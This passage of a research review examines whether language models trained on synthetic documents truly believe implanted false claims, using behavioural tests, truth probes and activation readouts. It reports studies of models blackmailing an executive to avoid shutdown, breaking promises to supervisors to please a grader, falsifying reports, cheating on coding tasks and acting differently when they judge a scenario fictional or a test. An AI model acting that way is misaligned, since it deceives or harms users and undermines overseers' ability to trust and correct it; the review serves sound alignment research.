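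A commenter who had worked with SDF supported the third reading. The trained model also scored very low on Open-Ended Belief and Generative Distinguish, so it had apparently not learned the claim well. Claude was unwilling to write the documents, so Lucassen used a Qwen model instead. The commenter guessed that some of the Qwen model's documents never clearly stated the claim, or stated it and then contradicted it.

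Lucassen's argument against the first reading is weaker than the other two points, because recommending Gatorade puts nobody at risk. Safety training may have taught Llama to refuse whenever a user proposes to drink bleach, whatever it believes about electrolytes. A fairer comparison would use a true claim that sounds equally alarming, such as that a few drops of plain household bleach can make water safe to drink in an emergency. If the model won't confirm that claim either, the bleach questions measure its caution about the word "bleach".

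The experiment did succeed in one respect, because making the danger plain cut the score of the model instructed to pretend from 100 to 20 per cent, as expected if pretence gives way to an outside goal. Qwen3-32B had also been much less willing to act on its persona's false belief when that would harm the user. Ordinary pretence would therefore be a poor explanation for a trained model that endorsed a dangerous claim 90 per cent of the time, but no model in the bleach experiment came close to that rate.

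The commenter proposed filtering the documents for consistency and implanting a claim that is harmless by itself but dangerous in combination with something else. The commenter's example was the claim that uranium is lighter than air, tested by asking whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. A model is more likely to write documents about a harmless claim, and the claim is less likely to trigger a refusal learned in safety training. But the model being tested must now recall the claim and combine it with the facts of the question, so a low score could also mean that it failed to do so.

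### When the model does not take the stakes as real

A few weeks later, Lucassen found another reason that harm can fail to end a pretence. He gave R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a scenario written about another developer's model. R1 has some safety training and refuses certain requests, but here it produced harmful output at once. Lucassen then labelled the scenario as fictional. R1 described the setting as fictional in its reasoning and still complied.

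A harmful action therefore doesn't prove that a model believes the claim that would justify it. If R1 believed nothing in the scenario was real, it may have seen no reason to stop, because no one would be harmed.

The earlier illustration can show how much this matters. Suppose the pretender thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the oven and the order are real, but gains the same $R$ from playing along either way. At the highest stakes, the value of acting becomes

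$$5 + 0.05\,(0.02 - 0.98 \times 99) = 0.15,$$

which is just positive. The pretender that stopped when $L$ was 9 now sets the oven to 450°F when $L$ is 99. Researchers who raise the stakes may even make a scenario less believable, and so make a pretender more willing to continue.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model that the situation is real. Sutradhar and Roger tried this with prompt-conditioned SDF, in which a model takes a claim from a tag in its prompt. They used a scenario from earlier Anthropic research, in which an email assistant named Alex learns from the inbox that an executive, Kyle, will shut it down at 5 pm and is having an affair. They tested whether the model would use the affair to pressure him.

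Sutradhar and Roger's trained version of Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed Kyle in 13 of 120 trials with no added fact. It did so in 8 of 120 when they used the tag to tell it that this was a real deployment with a live corporate mailbox, in 13 of 120 when they put the same text in an ordinary system prompt, and in 20 of 120 when they put it in the user's message. They conclude that the fact made no clear difference, and they do not claim that the model believed it.

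The trials could not have shown much about belief in any case. Even without the added fact, the model said it was being tested in only 5 of 120 trials, so there was little stated suspicion to remove. It is also unclear how believing the mailbox was real should affect the model's behavior. The belief might make the threat of shutdown more pressing or make the harm to Kyle count for more.

The original Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed Kyle in 121 of 240 trials. After both stages of training, the model did so in only 33 of 240, even with no relevant fact in the tag. A researcher who added a relevant fact and compared the trained model with the original could easily have mistaken the effect of the training for an effect of the fact.

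### What models do after training on documents

Most SDF experiments put no tag in the prompt at test time, and some measure actions. Slocum and colleagues found that their models used all but the egregious claims in practical tasks, but those tasks carried no particular penalty for being wrong. A stronger case comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They implanted claims about what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning.

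Researchers trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, never an AI acting on it, so the models had no behavior to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool during a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

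Højmark and colleagues ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when they said that it rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

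The 9 per cent figure is more informative. Before training on the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as the copy that still did so 87 per cent of the time. If it was pursuing a high score, as the study argues, then it hurt its own chances by giving up on the task because of a false claim about the grader. A model that was only pretending to believe the claim should have kept finishing the task. Both copies were trained on equal amounts of text about honesty, so a general reminder to be honest cannot explain the gap.

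A cued world could still explain this result, because the documents described situations much like the test. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late version's reasoning referred to a "doc snippet" about the leadership's views, although the prompt contained no such document. The model then worked out what the grader would want and broke its promise. A model can believe a claim that it remembers reading, but it might also recall the claim this way if it merely associated the text with a certain kind of task.

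Simpler tests on coding style resembled the situations in the documents less. The claims were about the grader's preferences, such as for one way of building a list in Python over another. The results show that a model's actions depend heavily on its goals. After training on the documents, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average. A version that other researchers had already trained to cheat for reward shifted by 86 points after the same training. The ordinary model's smaller shift may therefore reflect a weaker tendency to please the grader rather than doubt about the claim.

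Training on documents about one party can also change what a model infers about another. In a preliminary experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favors a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must approve of the law, and adopted the style. To rule this out, the researchers gave the parties opposing preferences in the main experiments. When the documents teach a single claim, such as the one about cakes, a change in behavior may also come from something else the model inferred.

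Other studies found that training on synthetic documents changed what models say more readily than what they do. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents shifted the sentiment of the model's answers to directly related questions, but not its behavior on practical tasks or its answers to loosely related questions. Training on conversations in which a speaker stated political views did affect a later task. However, facts about factory farming do not by themselves imply a particular action, so unchanged behavior is weak evidence that the model disbelieved them.

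*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports that the effect of training weakens as tests become less like the documents. OpenAI researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents describing AI systems that choose well, and a second copy on documents describing AI systems that choose badly. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. They differed clearly on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The difference mostly disappeared in conversation, and there was no difference on average across the tests in which the models acted on their own.

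This is indirect evidence about implanted claims, because the documents depicted AI conduct in invented scenarios and did not assert a false fact about the world. The later reinforcement learning may also have overwritten part of the effect. Still, the evidence is a reason not to predict how a model will behave in a long task from its answers to questions that resemble its training documents.

### Recalling a claim without using it

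A model that affirms a claim and then ignores it in a task may not have believed the claim, or it may have failed to recall it. Staff at Apollo dropped the document tag from their recipe because of such recall failures, but Højmark and colleagues found that recall stayed low in some test settings.

Models can also fail to use information in the prompt. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues put the competing preferences in the prompt instead of training the model on them. Unless they also asked the model to reason about those preferences, it often skipped them and wrote the code. A model is unlikely to have forgotten a sentence in its prompt, so failure to use a claim is poor evidence that the model disbelieves it.

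The overall rate of action cannot distinguish the two. If a model acts on the claim only when it has recalled it, then

$$P(\text{acts}) = P(\text{recalls}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{recalls}).$$

A model that believes the claim but often fails to recall it could act on it as often as a model that usually recalls it but doubts it. Suppose the first model recalls the claim in 30 per cent of trials and acts on it in 90 per cent of those, while the second recalls it in 90 per cent and acts on it in 30 per cent of those. Both act on the claim in 27 per cent of all trials.

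If the model writes out its reasoning, a researcher can estimate the two factors separately by sorting trials according to whether the reasoning mentions the claim. If the model often mentions the claim but seldom acts on it, that suggests disbelief or caution, while few mentions suggest poor recall. These estimates are rough because a model can use a claim without mentioning it, or think of it without writing it down. Running the same task with a true but rarely needed fact, such as that cakes need different settings at high altitude, would show how often the model overlooks things it certainly knows.

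A neutral reminder that cakes need a particular temperature helps the model recall the claim, but when errors are costly it can also make the model more careful. To separate these effects, the researcher could give the same kind of reminder for the genuine fact and compare how much the model's use of each increases. The researcher could also let the model finish its plan, then ask it to check every setting before the oven starts, without singling out the temperature. A model that believes the claim but overlooked it should change 350°F to 450°F. If the model mentions 450°F in its reasoning and still leaves the oven at 350°F, forgetting doesn't explain the choice.

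## Looking for signs of fiction or falsehood inside the model

High stakes can distinguish a trained model from one that is openly pretending. Slocum and colleagues tested models in scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm. In these scenarios, the model told to pretend used subtle false claims and false claims about events before the knowledge cutoff much less often than the SDF-trained models did. Ordinary pretence is therefore a poor explanation for the trained models' use of those claims. The result could still be explained by the prompt cueing a fictional world in which the claims are true, because the answer would be harmless in that world.

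A model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a prompt to its next word, might contain information that its answers leave out. In one test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored the results without comment. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) translated its activations at that point into words and got "fake", "injection" and "fraud", as they report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If a model silently treated the 450°F claim as false or fictional, its activations might translate into similar words.

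### How to read an activation

For each token of a text, a model holds a long list of numbers, the activation vector $h$, which every layer updates. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to statements labelled, for instance, as true or false, and then read $p$ as the probability that a new statement is true. The fitting uses any difference that predicts the labels, so a "truth" probe may measure something that only correlates with truth in the training examples.

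A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary,

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

with most of the $a_i$ equal to zero. Researchers call the directions $d_i$ features, and they work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which its $a_i$ is large.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, finds the words that an activation inclines the model to say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

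$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ on the final layer at that position and every later one, $t'$. They average over a thousand texts, so that the result reflects what the model could generally put into words and not what one particular context calls for. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's own output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the readout. The lens only finds concepts that fit into a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues show that much of the model's processing happens outside what it captures.

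### Truth probes accept prompted claims too

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard truth probes on 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions about real people, companies and other things, such as whether a certain Colombian airline belongs under "company" or "artist". They read the activations at layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, on the last token of the answer. They applied the probes to questions about the implanted claims, once with the false answer filled in and once with the true one.

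For most claims other than the most egregious, the probes classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. This is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because the same thing happened in the original model when a persuasive system prompt stated the claim. The prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged, so the probe results do not show whether a belief will last.

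The format of the test may be part of the reason. A probe trained on right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions could learn to recognise the answer the model would give, and a model pretending to believe a false claim would give the same false answer as one that believed it. When Slocum and colleagues put the same content into ordinary chat, the trained and prompted models' scores were more moderate, but the probes were less reliable in that format because they also misclassified many statements in the unaltered model.

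Adding the warning about false finetuning lowered the probe's scores more for prompted models than for trained ones. The models' answers had shown the same pattern, so the probe results matched the behavioral test but added little to it. A stricter check would be to run the probe on a model explicitly told to pretend, and to discard the probe if it classified that model's claims as true.

### Searching for any difference at all

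Slocum and colleagues next asked whether any single direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They call this adversarial probing because the probe is trained on the implanted claims. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects it had not been trained on. They then trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time and tested whether it could sort true from false statements about the one left out, so a direction that worked only for one subject, such as cakes, would fail.

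The implanted true claims are an important control because they require the probe to separate false claims from true ones with the same kind of training history. Without them, the probe could succeed by recognising anything the model had recently learned from synthetic documents.

The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff ones. Those three are better evidence of belief than the after-cutoff claims, because the model's earlier training contradicted them. When Slocum and colleagues left out the implanted true claims, the probe identified more of the before-cutoff falsehoods, though not all, which suggests that SDF leaves a trace of its own.

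The failed probe does not rule out a difference, because it searched only one layer for a single linear direction shared by all the false claims. A model could mark a claim as fiction in a way that this search would miss.

A probe that separates the implanted false claims from true ones doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them either. Slocum and colleagues warn that the two kinds of claim may differ because of incidental features of the training, such as the distribution of words in the documents. They add that a capable model that knew about SDF might use these differences to work out which of its beliefs were false. A difference that was harmless at first could then lead the model to disbelieve the claims.

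### What the probe was responding to

Slocum and colleagues fitted another probe to the same model to find out what separated the claims. They scored each feature of a sparse autoencoder by the dot product $w \cdot d_i$ of the probe's direction $w$ and the feature's direction $d_i$, then inspected the 20 features with the largest scores in either direction. Features with positive scores point towards what the probe classifies as true, and those with negative scores point towards the implanted falsehoods.

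| Texts that activate the feature | Score |
|---|---|
| False statements about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported but popular ideas | −0.29 |
| Impossible "what if" scenarios, mostly from physics | −0.26 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | +0.31 |
| True-or-false and other classification labels | +0.33 |
| Things that are normal or statistically typical | +0.34 |

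The "what if" feature responds to questions such as how much helium would lift an elephant. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may represent implanted claims somewhat like hypotheticals, as one would expect if it treated the documents as fiction. But several of their egregious claims are about impossible physics, including inverse-cube gravity and honeybees that break the sound barrier. The feature could respond to that subject matter even in a model that fully believed the claims. Comparing the feature's activity on each claim before and after SDF, and testing it on true but strange facts from physics, would help separate these explanations.

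The two features for ordinariness have a more mundane explanation. The synthetic documents use words for surprise and shock much more often than normal web text, because they tend to present the claim as unexpected but true. The probe may have picked up this tone. Researchers could remove the difference by writing the documents for the true claims in the same tone.

The conspiracy feature does not clearly indicate either belief or fictional framing. After SDF, the model has been trained on thousands of documents containing the claim but may still have reasons to doubt it, as with the claim that the moon landings were faked. It could then represent the claim as something people say, without believing it or treating it as fiction.

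### Counting words for falsity

Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to look for disbelief in Qwen3-8B. At each layer, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were on a list of falsity words. The list had 15 English terms, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese ones, because Qwen's readouts mix the two languages. In one version of the test, they read the activations at the end of the tag that states the claim, before the model had written anything. The table gives the average count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36.

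| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained with SDF on one claim | The false claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Trained with SDF on one claim | False claims from the other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The models each trained on a single claim give the clearest result. Their counts stayed fairly high for falsehoods they had not been trained on, so SDF had not stopped them from representing falsehood in general. For the claim it was trained on, each model's count was as low as the original model's count for a true claim. A model that internally represented its claim as false while repeating it should have had a higher count.

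The low count is harder to interpret for the prompt-conditioned model, which learned from documents on many claims to write text that agrees with whatever the tag states. The lens measures what the model is likely to output, and the training documents never describe the tagged claim as false. Training on them could therefore lower the count even if the model had learned only to avoid calling the claim false.

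Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens in similar situations without any interruption, and the model behaved better. Removing the representations of these words largely undid the improvement. Training a model to say certain things can therefore change the readout, and the representations it changes may also guide the model's actions. A lower falsity count could reflect a real change in how the model reasons, even if training first changed what the model says.

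Sutradhar and Roger had fitted their lens on the original model, so it could have missed a representation of falsity that training had moved rather than removed. To check, they fitted a new lens to each trained model and got the same results, with counts for true and false claims in the tag differing by at most 0.004. They also put simple false statements in the system prompt without the tag. The count was 1.74 for the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 for the trained models. When the same statements were inside the tag, the trained models' counts fell almost to zero. Training had therefore weakened the response to false statements in system prompts even without the tag, and adding the tag removed most of the remaining response.

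If the falsity count measures doubt, the model should be quicker to abandon claims with higher counts. Sutradhar and Roger tested this on 80 claims by comparing the count from the model's own responses with the share of conversations in which the claim survived two rounds of push-back. They found no relationship before reinforcement learning (rank correlation +0.03), but a negative correlation of −0.37 after it (95 per cent interval −0.53 to −0.16). Given one claim that the model sometimes kept and one that it always dropped, the count ranked the two correctly 47 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, no better than chance, and 79 per cent of the time after.

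The later result suggests that the count detects some doubt. In the earlier result, a low average count did not show which claims the model would defend. Counts so close to zero may have varied too little to predict anything, or the model may have abandoned claims for reasons unrelated to doubt, such as a tendency to agree with the user.

### Why a low falsity count leaves room for fiction

Someone absorbed in a Sherlock Holmes story who is asked where Holmes lives will answer "Baker Street" without thinking that the answer is false. On Nichols and Stich's account, a pretender doesn't have to keep reminding herself that the game is not real either. A model in a cued world would have even less reason to represent the claim as false while the cue is present. The lens results are therefore evidence mainly against the hypothesis that the model knowingly says something false, and much weaker evidence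 against the hypothesis that it is answering from within the world of its documents.

Sutradhar and Roger's word list reflects this limit. It includes Chinese terms for "forged" and "myth", but not the English words "fictional", "hypothetical" or "pretend". Counting such words would be a simple extension, and some evidence suggests it could work. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play characters other than Claude, "fictional" appeared in the lens output but not in the model's response. They saw little or no sign of this in the base model, so a researcher would have to check that the model under study produces the signal.

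Such representations can also affect what a model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 versions of the scenario in which it could blackmail an executive over an affair, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. They then removed the directions for these and related words, including "scenario" and "simulation", from the activations. The model said it was being tested in 3 per cent of trials, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, up from 0. Researchers could try the same intervention on a model that sets an oven to 450°F despite high stakes. If the model does so only because it takes the order to be imaginary, removing the fiction directions should make it more careful.

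A count of fiction words would still be ambiguous, because the lens lists words without showing what they refer to. In a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, the lens listed "fake" and "trick" at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests, and Gurnee and colleagues read them as signs of deceptive intent. The words appeared after SDF on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. "Fictional" might refer to the claim, to the user's scenario or to the character the model is playing. Asking the same question about a known fact would show how much of the count comes from the scenario.

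### Training a probe to recognise fiction

A probe trained only on true and false statements has no fictional examples to learn from, so how it classifies fiction is largely accidental. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) provide a better starting point in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They labelled statements as true, false or neither, and used a probe with a separate direction for each class. The "neither" class contains fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Their set of city statements has 700 fictional examples, half of them negated.

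Dies and colleagues then retrained their probes with the fictional statements labelled "true". In every subject they tested, the new probes still classified as true all but 8 per cent or less of the real truths that the old ones had. Apparently the same activations can support both a probe that groups fiction with truth and one that separates them, so researchers have to decide where fiction belongs when they label the data.

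The main risk with such a probe is that it might detect familiarity instead of truth. Dies and colleagues estimated familiarity from the probabilities that the models gave to the words. True statements were the most familiar on average, followed by false, fictional and invented ones. A probe could therefore separate fiction from fact by familiarity alone, but it would then misjudge an implanted claim that thousands of documents have made familiar. Dies and colleagues matched the letter patterns of invented names to those of real or fictional ones so that the probe could not rely on odd spelling. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes checking invented places against a database of place names and the web, with the caveat that nobody can be sure a string never appeared in a model's training data.

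Most claims implanted by SDF concern real things, such as baking temperatures, rather than invented places like Bikini Bottom. A fiction probe for SDF would therefore also need training examples of fictional statements about real things, such as the outcome of the Second World War in an alternate-history novel. The examples should include the same sentence asserted as fact, supposed for the sake of argument, and spoken by a character in a story. Otherwise the probe could learn which subjects tend to occur in fiction. Some examples should omit markers like "once upon a time", because a plain question about cakes has none, and the researcher wants to know whether the model retrieves the claim's fictional status from memory.

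The most useful examples would come from models that researchers already know believe a claim or are pretending to. Researchers could get examples of pretence from a model instructed to pretend, or from one trained on conversations with a "pretend" system prompt, once that prompt is restored. They could get examples of recently learned belief by training a model on documents about true claims, written in the same style as the false ones. They should keep whole claims and whole kinds of fiction out of the probe's training set to test whether it works on new ones. They should also recheck the probe on known facts and known fiction after each SDF run, since per-fact SDF can make a model more likely to call unrelated invented things real. If the probe cannot detect fiction in a model known to be pretending, its failure to detect fiction for the 450°F claim is not evidence that the model believes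 the claim.
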